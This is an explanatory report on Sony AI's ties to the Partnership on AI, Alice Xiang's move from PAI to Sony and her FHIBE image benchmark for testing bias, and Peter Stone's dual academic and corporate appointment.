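# Sony AI's ties to the Partnership on AI, universities and industry bodies

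## Sony's membership of the Partnership on AI

Sony AI is the artificial intelligence research company of the Sony Group, the Japanese maker of electronics, games, music, films and image sensors. Its parent, called Sony Corporation until 2021, announced it in November 2019 and set it up in April 2020. According to the announcement (Sony AI, 2019), the company would have offices in Japan, Europe and the United States and begin with projects in gaming, imaging and sensing, and gastronomy. AI ethics was among its other research topics. Hiroaki Kitano, a roboticist and biologist who was president of the group's older research company, Sony Computer Science Laboratories (Sony CSL), became the first global head of Sony AI. Peter Stone, a professor of computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, headed the American site. Alice Xiang, who leads Sony's work on AI ethics, came to the company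 from the Partnership on AI.

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a US nonprofit in which companies, charities, media organisations and universities work on good practice for AI. Sony Group has been a member since 2017, before Sony AI existed. Sony AI is not itself a member, though public documents sometimes use the two names interchangeably.

### How the Partnership works

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society (PAI) in September 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that each company would have one representative on a ten-member board. The founders said the partnership would conduct research and recommend best practices but did not intend to lobby governments. Apple joined in early 2017, as did six directors from nonprofit organisations, and PAI now counts Apple among its founding companies. PAI's *About Us* page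 still describes the organisation as neither a trade group nor an advocacy group.

The Partnership on AI's bylaws require half its board to come from companies and half from nonprofits, according to its *Transparency and Governance* page. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind share one seat. Directors approve the overall research strategy and oversee the finances. They do not decide what individual projects conclude, a rule meant to keep companies from influencing findings that could cost them money.

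The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a small organisation. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers the calendar year 2024, reports 28 employees and revenue of about $9.0 million, including $8.4 million in contributions. The year before, PAI took in $6.5 million and spent about $1.5 million more than that. In its report on 2025, it put the corporate share of revenue at 53% and the philanthropic share at 47%. PAI treats the companies' main funding as general support that no donor can earmark for a project, so a company cannot use it to buy a particular report, but PAI still depends on money from the industry whose practices it hopes to improve.

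Member organisations of the Partnership on AI (PAI), which it calls Partners, subscribe to eight principles, the *Tenets*, which they "believe in and endeavor to uphold". Several concern listening to the public, open research on the social effects of AI, and accountability to "a broad range of stakeholders". Under the sixth and most extensive, members work to protect privacy and security, to make AI research robust and reliable, and to oppose uses of AI that would violate human rights or international conventions. The seventh holds that people should be able to understand how AI systems operate. None of the eight sets a threshold, a deadline, a duty to report or a penalty.

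To join the Partnership on AI (PAI), an organisation applies and the board approves its application. The organisation then belongs to a community that professes the Tenets, and a company makes a charitable contribution every year. Everything else is optional, including the ways of taking part listed on PAI's *Our Partners* page: attending meetings, helping PAI's staff write guidance, sitting on the steering committees of its programmes, running pilot projects and adopting its recommendations.

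Partner status does not imply a seat on the board, and most Partners have none. The founding companies choose who fills their seats. Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors* reports that Apple and Facebook replaced their directors. Donating is more closely tied to membership, because a company must donate to be a member, but a foundation may donate for reasons unrelated to the Tenets. Joining also does not mean endorsing the detailed frameworks that PAI publishes on particular subjects. The framework on synthetic media (images, sound and video that AI generates or alters) has its own group of supporters, who signed up to it separately.

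### Sony's record as a Partner

Sony joined the Partnership on AI (PAI) on 16 May 2017, the day Data & Society (2017), a research institute and fellow new member, announced its own membership. PAI admitted 22 organisations that day, fourteen of them nonprofits. The eight companies were eBay, Intel, McKinsey, Salesforce, SAP, Sony, Zalando and Cogitai, a start-up that Stone had co-founded. PAI highlighted Kitano as one of the new representatives and linked his work to human-AI collaboration, one of its programme's themes.

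Sony's stated interests were close to Kitano's. In the Partnership on AI's member profile, "Sony Corporation" wished to contribute to discussions of how to design collaboration between people and AI, and of how to use AI in advanced robotics and in products with different levels of autonomy. The profile does not mention fairness or bias, the subjects for which Sony AI's ethics team later became known. Sony CSL's notice, *Partnership on AI*, also names Sony as the member, with the president of Sony CSL as its representative. Kitano himself is the main link between Sony AI and Sony's joining the Partnership, since he represented the parent company in 2017 while at Sony CSL and headed the new subsidiary three years later.

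In a presentation on human rights, Sony (2022) called itself the first Japanese company to take part in the Partnership on AI (PAI). PAI's *Annual Report 2025* still lists Sony as one of well over a hundred Partners.

It is much harder to establish how active Sony has been. It has no visible seat on the board. The Partnership on AI's *Our Team* page lists directors from Amazon, Apple, Capital One, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no other companies. Intel and Capital One were not founders, so a non-founder such as Sony could also have a seat. When the Partnership on AI changed its board leadership in 2026, the new chair came from the BBC and the two vice-chairs from Capital One and a nonprofit. None of the three directors it had added shortly before, Christina Colclough, Helen King and Roslyn Docktor, is from Sony.

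Sony also appears to be absent from PAI's working bodies, as far as their rosters are public. In 2023, PAI set up the Global Task Force for Inclusive AI to write guidance on involving the public in the design of AI. None of its eighteen named members is from Sony, though they include people from eBay and Intel, which joined PAI on the same day as Sony. Eighteen supporters of PAI's synthetic media framework supplied case studies of how they had applied it, but there is no public sign that Sony was one of them. No named Sony role on a steering committee has been found either.

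This is weak evidence of inactivity, because PAI publishes its members' names but seldom reveals which of them contributed to a given policy paper, as a reporter noted in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). Sony staff may have commented on drafts without being named. The one public sign of support is a testimonial that PAI has carried on its home page, which calls its approach "key to driving change in large corporate organizations". It is credited to "Sony AI", although the Partner is Sony. The testimonial shows that somebody at Sony AI valued the organisation, but it gives no example of anything that changed.

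### The Tenets in Sony's own rules

The best evidence that membership had some effect inside Sony is a diagram in Japanese-language slides by its AI Ethics Office, which lists PAI's Tenets among the sources for the Sony Group AI Ethics Guidelines. Sony issued the guidelines in September 2018, sixteen months after joining, and they apply to every officer and employee who uses AI or does research on it. According to the diagram, the drafters also drew on Sony's founding prospectus, code of conduct and mission statement, and on three other outside documents: the ethical guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the AI development guidelines of Japan's communications ministry, and the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers agreed at a conference in California in 2017.

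The guidelines have seven headings: better lives and a better society, stakeholder engagement, trusted products and services, privacy, fairness, transparency, and the development of AI together with education. Most have a counterpart in the Tenets, which also cover privacy, public benefit, dialogue with stakeholders and systems that people can understand. Fairness has no counterpart, and the word does not appear in the eight Tenets, so Sony's drafters must have taken that heading from another source or come up with it themselves. Sony's list has no separate heading for the Tenet on opposing uses that violate human rights.

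In 2019 Sony created an AI ethics committee to review uses of AI against the guidelines and make recommendations. The chief executive picks the chair, the chair appoints the members, and working groups include staff from the business units. The same year Sony adopted a policy of evaluating all its AI-related products. The evaluations started in 2021, when Sony set up the AI Ethics Office, which serves as the committee's secretariat, and added an assessment to its quality-management rules for electronics, with finance and entertainment to come later. Sony carried out at least 100 assessments in 2022.

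Earlier slides, from when a unit called the AI Collaboration Office did this work, give an idea of what an assessment involves. Sony turns each heading of the guidelines into checks: whether the product's purpose is socially acceptable, what happens if it misrecognises something or somebody misuses it, whether an attacker could extract personal data from the model, and whether it treats people differently according to sensitive attributes. The product team documents the data and the model, keeps logs so that engineers can trace a failure, and plans how Sony would explain an incident, apologise and pay compensation where necessary. The review is supposed to continue from planning through development to mass production and sale.

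This is much more specific than anything in the Tenets, and it is the part that could stop a bad product. The slides don't show whether it has, as they contain no figure for products that Sony changed, delayed or dropped after an assessment. They also give no total of AI products to compare the hundred with. In a more recent article in the Japanese telecommunications quarterly New Breeze (2025), Sony's AI Acceleration Department described an internal chatbot with 50,000 active users across 210 group companies in August 2025, and named the AI ethics department among those that had helped to set its rules. That indicates how far the ethics staff's remit now extends, but it is not a later count of assessments.

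Sony AI is involved only indirectly, since the guidelines, committee and office belong to its parent, the Sony Group. However, Masahiro Fujita, who presented the programme in *Sony Group AI Ethics Activity*, was simultaneously a vice president in the parent's AI Collaboration Office and a director at Sony AI.

### Whether membership changes conduct

The case for PAI's influence on Sony needs three premises: that the Tenets require something of a company, that Sony acted on that requirement, and that Sony would not have done the same thing anyway.

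The Tenets require little that an outsider could check. It is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise to "strive" or "endeavor," and PAI's membership shows that organizations can act very differently under the same eight sentences. VentureBeat pointed out that in 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were campaigning for bans on facial recognition, while Amazon and Microsoft were among its best-known vendors. All four were Partners. General principles may still be useful because they oblige a company to write specific ones, as Sony did, but in that case the obligation came from Sony's own guidelines and quality rules.

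Sony does rather well on the second premise. It cited the Tenets, and within four years it had a committee, an office and a procedure that product teams had to follow. Many companies have published AI principles and done nothing further. The weakness of this account is that it comes entirely from Sony.

The third premise is the weak point in the argument. The Tenets are public, so a company can borrow from them without joining. They were one of four outside sources for the guidelines, and not a very distinct one. The news site Xconomy observed in *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017) that several of PAI's themes followed the Asilomar principles closely. Without the Tenets, the guidelines would probably look much the same.

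Sony has also given reasons for its actions that do not depend on pressure from PAI. In the earlier slides, it traces its concern with the quality of AI back to 1999, when it ran a risk assessment on the recognition technology in its robot dog AIBO. It was building the assessment process jointly with Microsoft, in connection with an image sensor that has built-in AI. Microsoft is a founder of PAI, but the slides describe a bilateral project and do not tie it to the Partnership. *Sony believes this is key for its A.I. future* (Vanian, 2021) quotes Xiang as saying that Sony was acting "at an early stage, voluntarily" because it wanted to be competitive in the long term.

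Other firms offer a rough check on whether PAI membership influenced Sony's AI policy. JEITA, the Japanese electronics industry association, has collected its members' AI policies, including Sony's guidelines and those of JVCKenwood, which is not in PAI's 2025 list of Partners. Evidently a Japanese electronics company can develop an AI policy without PAI. This one case doesn't settle much, particularly as Sony may have moved earlier or gone further because of its membership.

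Membership could still have contributed to Sony's guidelines by bringing AI ethics to managers' attention sooner, or by giving staff who wanted a committee something to cite. The AI Ethics Office says the purpose of its outside collaborations is to study how others work, get expert advice and spread it within Sony. Sony joined PAI in 2017 and its guidelines followed in 2018, which fits this explanation. The dates fit equally well if Sony was already interested in AI ethics and both joined PAI and wrote guidelines for that reason. Telling the two explanations apart would require drafts or minutes from 2017 and 2018, and Sony has not published any.

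Doubts about PAI's influence extend beyond Sony's case. On 13 October 2020 Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned after about a year as a Partner. It had joined with reservations, and in *Artificial intelligence*, the post announcing its membership, it called ethical principles only "a first step" that binding safeguards had to follow. In its resignation letter it described an "increasingly smaller role for civil society" within PAI. It had not found that PAI changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, a position it recognised PAI would not adopt.

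Access Now's two complaints deserve different weight. The disagreement over a ban reflects Access Now's own aims, and PAI was never likely to endorse one because it has to keep both Amazon and the ACLU as members. The complaint about company behaviour is more serious because it concerns PAI's main purpose. Access Now had no obvious interest in belittling an organisation it had joined, though its complaint reflects only one member's experience over one year.

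Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, responded in VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She said corporate members had already made some "incremental choices" because of their involvement. As an example, she cited Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a deepfake detection challenge, but this was a PAI project and not a change in how either company ran its business. She also believed that PAI's work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies handled those problems internally, but she would not name the companies. On facial recognition, she said PAI decides case by case where it can be most useful.

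Six years later, PAI's leadership is asking for the same evidence as its critics. "The responsible AI field does not lack principles," its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said in a July 2026 PAI release. "What it lacks is proof". PAI announced a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will document what they have done and with what effect, and an annual report that will assess the record. The public will get access in spring 2027. An evident weakness of the plan is that the organisations supply the entries themselves and some Partners are helping to pay for the work. The first contributors PAI named were BBC StoryWorks and the think tank New America. If Sony contributes, the useful entry would be the number of products changed by an ethics assessment, which is missing from its slides.

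## Alice Xiang's move from the Partnership on AI to Sony

Sony's link to PAI through Alice Xiang is separate from membership and comes from her having worked for both. She ran research at PAI, where companies, civil society and academics work on common advice, and then took her research questions, methods and contacts to Sony. She was not on loan from PAI, and there is no public sign of an agreement between the two organisations about her work. Whatever she brought to Sony depended on her, whereas a formal agreement can outlast the people who negotiate it.

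### From PAI to Sony

At PAI, Xiang was Head of Fairness, Transparency, and Accountability Research and a member of the leadership team. She is a lawyer and statistician, and this was her first job in AI ethics. Years earlier, as a data scientist at a technology company, she had built a commercial model on data she knew was unrepresentative, and she had no guidelines on what to do about it.

Xiang seems most likely to have moved in late 2020, though the exact date is not public. In *Sights on AI*, a 2024 interview on Sony AI's website, she says she began by creating the company's ethics research lab in 2020. A paper presented in March 2021 still lists both employers, and in May 2021 she wrote that she had "recently" joined.

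In the interview, Xiang says the job attracted her because it combined research with practical application and gave her a chance to influence AI ethics both inside Sony and in the wider industry. She gave a more strategic reason in her May 2021 announcement, *Launching our AI Ethics Research Flagship*. American companies and European regulators dominated the field, and she thought Sony, with businesses from music to image sensors, could offer a different perspective. Both accounts appeared on her new employer's website, so they were unlikely to mention pay or frustrations at PAI.

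According to her Sony AI profile, Xiang now oversees policy across the Sony group's business units as Global Head of AI Governance and a vice president at Sony. She also directs a research lab as Lead Research Scientist at Sony AI. Her lab can therefore develop a test for bias, and her governance office can see whether product teams use it.

### What practitioners told PAI

The PAI study most relevant to her later work is *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2020). To find out whether an algorithm treats groups of people differently, a developer usually has to know who belongs to which group, and many companies do not have that information. The researchers asked practitioners why. Xiang was the senior author, and PAI funded the research.

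They interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations, with no more than five from any one. Thirty-four worked for commercial technology companies, and about 80% of the participants worked in the United States. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts, mailing lists, LinkedIn, press reports and referrals. In video calls of 60 to 75 minutes, they asked about particular attempts to use demographic data to test for bias: what data the person had wanted, who had to approve the request and what happened. They drew themes from a quarter of the transcripts and then coded the full set. A sample like this can show what obstacles exist but not how common each is, and it probably over-represents companies that already had somebody working on fairness.

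Almost every participant described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Companies that collected their own data nearly always had data on age and gender, but few had data on race outside employment, healthcare and some financial services. A product manager at a social media company said people asked "Where's race?" after every assessment.

Privacy law was one reason. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to race as a "special category" of data, but not to age or gender. Few participants thought the GDPR ruled out collecting such data altogether, and Britain's data protection regulator had published guidance on using it to test for bias. Legal teams still tended to refuse, even at American companies, because refusing was less risky.

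US anti-discrimination law requires mortgage lenders to collect demographic data but nearly bars lenders offering other kinds of credit from doing so. Regulators expect both to avoid discrimination. Where lenders cannot ask about race, they estimate it from surnames and addresses. Compliance staff then test the finished model for discrimination and send it back if it fails, so the engineers never see the data. In less regulated industries, companies feared that measuring discrimination without fixing it would create evidence for a lawsuit.

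Other obstacles came from inside the companies. Fairness teams had to justify requests for data by promising better business results, and often had no established way of getting their recommendations adopted. Managers worried about how the public would react if a technology company started asking users their race. The practitioners also had doubts, because optional surveys drew few answers and official forms offered too few categories. Adding categories would leave too few people in each, and combining just five attributes with four options each would create 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 groups.

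In one healthcare case, a model predicted worse sepsis outcomes for patients who spoke English as a second language. Staff traced part of the problem to a lack of Spanish-language material about the infection, which they could not have done if someone had deleted the language field to make the model fairer.

Andrus and colleagues recommended clearer laws, methods that protect privacy and a real say for the people whose data companies use. They did not conclude that companies should simply collect more data.

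Xiang also worked on how legal and technical definitions of fairness conflict, including in her 2021 article *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*. The technical definitions also conflict with one another. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, a risk tool flags 80% of the reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group, it flags 50 people, including 10 of the 50 who would not reoffend (20%). In the second, it flags 20 people, including 4 of the 80 who would not reoffend (5%). A developer could even out these error rates by setting a different threshold for each group, but Xiang (2022) notes in *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"* that US law may treat doing so as discrimination.

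### Being seen and being mis-seen

At Sony, Xiang began working on photographs. She had already mentioned the conflict between testing for bias and protecting demographic data in her May 2021 announcement. That September she presented *Being "Seen" vs. "Mis-seen"* (2021) at We Robot, a conference on robotics and law, and a Harvard law journal published the full article a year later.

Xiang describes people as "seen" when pictures of their faces or bodies are used to develop a computer vision system, and "mis-seen" when the finished system fails on them, for instance by not detecting their faces or mistaking them for someone else. People would like to avoid both, but a system that has learned from few pictures of a group is more likely to mis-see its members.

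Her main example is Diversity in Faces, a dataset that IBM built to reduce bias in facial recognition. IBM took the photographs from Flickr under licences that covered copyright, but the people pictured had not agreed to this use. Lawsuits followed, including some against Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had used the dataset to make their own models fairer.

Xiang cites the PAI interviews repeatedly, including for the finding that legal teams often block the use of sensitive data. She adds difficulties specific to images. Vendors had quoted her up to $40 per picture, and photographs taken to order tend to look staged. If people can withdraw their consent, the company must keep enough identifying information to find their pictures. Balance is also hard to achieve, because three gender categories, three age groups, five ancestries, five types of scene, three camera angles and two lighting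 conditions produce 1,350 combinations.

Xiang considers several remedies, including exemptions from privacy law, trusted third parties to collect the data, and a legal right not to be disproportionately mis-seen. She thinks exemptions involve the most serious trade-offs.

### How Sony AI built FHIBE

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE, pronounced "Feebee") is her lab's attempt to collect such photographs properly. Sony AI released it in November 2025. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, published in *Nature*.

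Three data vendors recruited adults online. Participants had to pass a short English test to show that they could understand the consent form. It was designed to comply with the GDPR and explained how Sony AI would use and disclose the images, what sensitive data it would process and what rights participants had. Everyone who knowingly appeared in a picture had to sign, including a friend standing beside the main subject. Vendors could not coach people through signing up or pay them to recruit others, since either might put pressure on participants. The team used an image generator to paint over strangers and number plates in the background, and checked the results by hand.

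The vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and Sony AI compared their rates with international wage data. The median payment to the people pictured was twelve times the applicable minimum wage.

Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and features such as skin tone and hair type, according to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025). Sony AI asked for pronouns because people usually disclose them more readily than their sex or gender identity, and for ancestry because racial categories differ between countries. A vendor's checker who disagreed about a visible feature such as eye colour could add a second label but not overwrite the participant's. Checkers could not dispute pronouns. Sony AI publishes data on disability, pregnancy, height and weight only in aggregate.

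Participants can withdraw at any time and keep the money. Sony AI then removes their pictures and, if possible, replaces them with similar ones. It tells registered users to delete the old material, as the terms of use require, but relies on them to comply because it cannot delete files from their computers.

The first release contained 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Sony AI had bought 28,703 images and discarded 5,855 of them, about a fifth, because of problems with consent or copyright forms. It spent about $308,500 on the images and about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and the data platform. The total was roughly $74 per published image, excluding the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at least part-time.

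### What the tests found

Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test existing models on eight tasks: finding people, finding faces, locating body joints, outlining bodies, labelling parts of the face, checking whether two pictures show the same person, reconstructing faces and sharpening low-resolution ones. They also tested CLIP, which matches pictures with text, and BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures.

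For seven of the eight tasks they could score each image, and they measured the gap between groups as

D = 1 − (median score of the worst group ÷ median score of the best group).

For example, D is 0.2 when the medians are 0.8 and 1.0. The researchers counted only groups of at least ten people and differences that passed a strict test of statistical significance. The largest gaps appeared between groups defined by several traits at once. Models tended to do best on people who were young, light-skinned or of Asian ancestry, and worst on people over 50, dark-skinned or of African ancestry.

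There were many exceptions. RetinaFace, a face detector, did worst on a group of men of African ancestry, while MTCNN, another detector, did worst on a group of men of European ancestry and best on a group of women of African ancestry. (FHIBE records pronouns, so "men" and "women" here mean people who use "he" and "she".)

The detailed labels helped explain some of the gaps. RetinaFace missed men more often partly because of baldness. Face-labelling models did worse on older people largely because of grey and white facial hair. Three models that compare faces were less accurate for women, which the researchers traced to more varied hairstyles. An engineer could use this finding to make a model handle varied hairstyles better without collecting more pictures of women.

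CLIP gave a gender-neutral label to 69% of men but only 38% of women, as though men were the default. BLIP-2 got women's pronouns wrong about five times as often as men's. When the researchers asked BLIP-2 what crime a person had committed, it gave toxic answers when it should have declined to answer, and did so more often for men, people with darker skin and people of African or Asian ancestry. These results are a poor guide to today's products, since CLIP dates from 2021 and BLIP-2 from 2023.

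FHIBE's images are less varied than those taken from the web, with people mostly centred and close to the camera, and many models scored better on it than on web-based tests. Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* calls the dataset "demographically balanced", but this overstates the balance. About 45% of the images come from Africa and 4% from Europe. Dividing people by pronoun, age, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each.

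Sony AI removed 3,848 images that it suspected were fraudulently submitted by someone other than the person pictured. In a random sample of 400 of the remaining subjects, it found 14 more whose pictures were already online. Vendors had offered more money for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave others a reason to pose as them. Removing the suspect images left fewer older and lighter-skinned people in the dataset.

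There is still little evidence of FHIBE's use. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), a month after the release, Xiang said that several Sony teams were checking their models with it, that the group's ethics assessments had begun to include it, and that many outside institutions had downloaded it. She gave no names or figures. Nature included her in its "Ones to Watch" for 2026. According to Sony AI (2025), the journal credited her with showing that developers can train models on ethically sourced images. This is a misunderstanding, because FHIBE's terms forbid training except for tools that reduce bias, and the dataset is far too small to train a large model.

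### What self-reported data can solve

The product manager whose colleagues kept asking about race worked for a company that might have wanted to know whether its face detector missed people of African ancestry more often than others. At the time of the interviews, the company could have asked users their race, but its lawyers might have blocked the question and users might have ignored it. It could also have had someone guess people's race from their pictures, which many practitioners considered an affront to dignity.

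With FHIBE, the company can test its detector without learning any user's race, because the pictures show people who have stated their own ancestry and agreed to this use. The company compares how many faces the detector finds in each group, then repeats the comparison among people of similar age and skin tone.

FHIBE makes measurement much easier, but several obstacles from the interviews remain. The company's users may take darker or more crowded pictures than FHIBE's participants, so a good result may not carry over to the product. Ancestry is also the wrong measure if the harm depends on how others perceive somebody's race, a case that one interviewee raised. FHIBE does not help with loan or hiring decisions, which do not involve photographs. Many of the practitioners' difficulties were also about what follows measurement. If the test reveals a gap, the fairness team must still persuade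 managers to pay for a remedy, and the lawyers have a new reason to worry because the company now knows about the problem.

### How much of this came from PAI

The best evidence that PAI influenced FHIBE is Xiang's statement to AIhub that she "first became interested in this topic while working at the Partnership on AI". Her publications support this, as the law journal article relies on the PAI interviews at several points and the Nature paper cites them in its introduction. In 2022, she and former PAI colleagues, including McKane Andrus and Jeffrey Brown, published a study of why people from minority groups leave AI teams.

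Xiang has also told the story differently. In *FHIBE*, a post for Springer Nature, she says her team at Sony AI realised the data was a problem when it began working on computer vision. In the Sony AI interview, she traces her concern about biased data to 2014. All three accounts can be true, but they make it hard to say how much PAI contributed.

The idea could also have come from outside PAI. A 2019 study by Holstein and colleagues, which the Nature paper also cites, had reported that practitioners lacked demographic data. In 2021 Meta released Casual Conversations, a set of videos for fairness testing made with paid, consenting participants. In 2023 it added FACET, a larger image benchmark mentioned in Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing*, though FACET's images were licensed from third parties. Large companies were therefore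 developing data for fairness testing without Xiang.

PAI seems to have funded research that helped Xiang define a problem, which she then pursued with Sony's money. No public evidence shows that PAI helped design FHIBE, and the Nature paper lists Sony AI as every author's affiliation. There is also no evidence that Sony hired her because it was a PAI Partner, although membership may have made the introduction easier.

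### Who gains when researchers move

Xiang's career illustrates why a researcher might do more good at a company. The direct costs of the FHIBE dataset, about $760,000, would have taken about 8% of PAI's 2024 revenue, and the project involved almost as many people as PAI employs. Xiang's office also reviews Sony's products, while PAI has no power over what its members make. Sony AI published the dataset, so its competitors can benefit too.

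Xiang's move raises the worry that bodies like PAI become training grounds for the companies they are meant to advise. PAI lost the head of a research programme to one of its own members. Practitioners from 26 organisations had described their employers' failings to a nonprofit, and they might be more guarded with somebody from a rival company. A Sony vice president also cannot criticise Sony as an outsider could. In her article on privacy, Xiang discloses her affiliations and is wary of exemptions from privacy law, but readers have more reason to examine her argument than if she had published it from PAI, because Sony is a major maker of image sensors. PAI is not fully independent of industry either, since it gets about half its money from companies.

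People in the industry evidently still talk to Xiang, which is some evidence against the fear about candour. For a study published in 2024, her team and university researchers interviewed 30 people who build datasets. She also told AIhub that she had spoken to many other companies while planning FHIBE.

The loss to PAI is harder to assess, because nobody knows what studies she would have led there. On the public evidence, the move did more good than harm, mainly because Sony AI released FHIBE for anyone to use. That judgement would be firmer if Sony published its own FHIBE test results and explained what its product teams changed in response.

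## Peter Stone's two posts and the AI100 study

Unlike Xiang, who left one employer for another, Peter Stone has worked for a university and Sony at the same time since 2019. In a dual appointment like his, one person holds lasting posts at both institutions and answers to both. A consultant sells a company a limited amount of advice and usually manages nobody there. A professor on sabbatical leaves for a term or a year and then returns. In sponsored research, the company pays the university for a project, and the professor remains employed only by the university. All four arrangements give a company some influence on academic work, but a dual appointment probably gives it the most, because the professor shares responsibility for how well the company does.

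### Professor and chief scientist

Stone holds an endowed chair in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin) and heads the department. He founded and directs the Learning Agents Research Group, which works on robots and programs that learn to act by themselves. He was also the founding director of Texas Robotics, which brings together robotics groups from across campus. UT Austin's *Medium Bio* lists him as a founding member of the executive team of Good Systems, a university programme on the ethics of AI.

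Stone worked at AT&T's research laboratories from 1999 to 2002. In 2015 he co-founded Cogitai, a start-up focused on continual learning, in which a system keeps learning new tasks without losing old skills, and he was its president and chief operating officer until 2019. Sony invested in Cogitai in 2016, but the size of its stake is not public. The two companies joined the Partnership on AI on the same day in 2017, so Stone had ties to Sony well before Sony AI existed.

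Sony chose Stone in 2019 to lead the American arm of its new research company. Carlson reported in the Austin American-Statesman (*UT professor to lead new Sony AI division*) that the arm would open a laboratory in Austin, where his university is based. Stone was also a senior vice president of Sony Corporation of America. In July 2024 Sony AI named him chief scientist, to guide key projects, mentor researchers and keep ethical considerations "at the forefront" (Sony AI, 2024).

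Stone's position at Sony is less clear than his position at UT. The university's news article on the promotion calls him chief scientist and deputy president, but Sony AI's website lists Pete Wurman as deputy president. Sony Research, a separate subsidiary that the Sony Group set up in 2023, lists Stone as an executive director. In July 2026, *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen et al., 2026) listed him at another company, Sony Corporate Technology Center America. Twelve of the paper's 41 authors, including Wurman and Sony AI's president, Michael Spranger, have the note "Work done while at Sony" by their names, which suggests that they have left. Sony seems to have moved much of this research out of Sony AI, but there appears to be no public announcement explaining the change.

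That paper is a good example of what the Sony post involves. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A program trained this way normally ends up with one way of doing its task. Capobianco and colleagues wanted users to be able to choose the manner as well, so they split the reward into a fixed part for the task and an adjustable part for style:

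r(s, a; θ) = r<sub>task</sub>(s, a) + Σ θ<sub>i</sub> r<sub>style i</sub>(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action and each θ<sub>i</sub> is the weight on one style. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, one style penalises tyre wear. A high weight makes the program drive gently, which is slower but saves its tyres. A negative weight turns the penalty into a reward, and the car drifts through corners. The program trains on many different weights and receives the current ones as an input, so a user can change them later without retraining it. For the adventure game Horizon Forbidden West, the team trained a program on 18 styles of fighting. To help it learn more from each recorded move, they also scored the move under four other random style settings.

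The third test used a free simulated humanoid, and the team published the code for it. A university group could have done that part, but it would have had more trouble assembling a team this size and getting two of Sony's commercial games to experiment on.

### Keeping the two jobs apart

In *Building Industry Bridges*, a UT Austin news article on the appointment, Stone calls the university his "home base" and notes that the Sony laboratory "does not have a campus affiliation". UT is therefore not a partner in the laboratory, and students who join Stone's group do not become part of Sony AI. The separation is only institutional, since Stone leads research on similar subjects for both employers in the same city.

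UT relies on disclosure and review to handle Stone's personal financial interests. Papers from his university group carry a standard notice. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), the notice identifies him as chief scientist of Sony AI and states that he "receives financial compensation for that role" and that UT has reviewed and approved the terms under its policy on objectivity in research. The same wording appears in *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025), a paper about a course at the university. The group had updated the notice by September 2026. In *STARS* (2026), a paper on how robots interact with people, the employer is "Sony CTC", presumably short for Corporate Technology Center.

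The notice is useful in the paper on AI companions, for example, because Sony makes the robot dog AIBO and may have a commercial interest in what researchers conclude about artificial companions. Readers who know of Stone's salary can take that into account. The acknowledgements also list the group's funders, which include the National Science Foundation, the US Army and Navy research offices, the defence research agency DARPA and Lockheed Martin, but not Sony. On this evidence, Sony pays Stone but does not fund his university laboratory, so the arrangement is quite different from sponsored research.

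Readers do not learn how much Sony pays Stone, how he divides his time or what conditions UT attached to its approval. The conditions matter most. A reviewer would want to know who owns an idea he has on a day when he works for both, whether his students may take jobs or internships under him at Sony, and who decides if a departmental matter affects the company. The last question is more pressing now that he heads the department. UT may have good answers to these questions, but outsiders cannot learn them from an approval notice.

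Sony AI's website makes the separation less clear. Its *Peter Stone* page lists papers from his university work alongside those from his Sony team, so a visitor could easily count them all as Sony AI's output. The list includes *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), on priorities for AI research and policy, which Stone wrote with Eric Horvitz, Vincent Conitzer and Sheila McIlraith in connection with the Stanford study described below.

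### Do dual appointments keep professors teaching?

UT argues that dual appointments protect both universities and companies by letting professors work in industry without leaving academia. If companies hire professors away completely, fewer experts remain to train the next generation, and the companies eventually run short of recruits. Don Fussell, then head of UT's computer science department, described this to The New York Times as companies "eating their seed corn". Stone is one of several UT professors who have held dual roles. UT also mentions Inderjit Dhillon, who worked at Amazon, and Kristen Grauman, who worked with Facebook's AI laboratory.

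The argument assumes that departures do real damage, and there is good evidence that they do. In a 2024 article in The Journal of Finance, Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. Students from the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. Gofman and Jin thought this was most likely because the students had learned less about AI. Start-ups are a narrow measure of education, but the finding fits Fussell's worry. It does not show that offering those professors a second job would have kept them teaching.

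The argument also assumes that the professor would otherwise have left, which is doubtful in Stone's case. He had already left a full-time industry career at AT&T for a university, and he kept his professorship throughout his four years at Cogitai. Nothing he has said in public suggests that he would have given it up for Sony. UT might have kept him anyway, and perhaps had more of his time.

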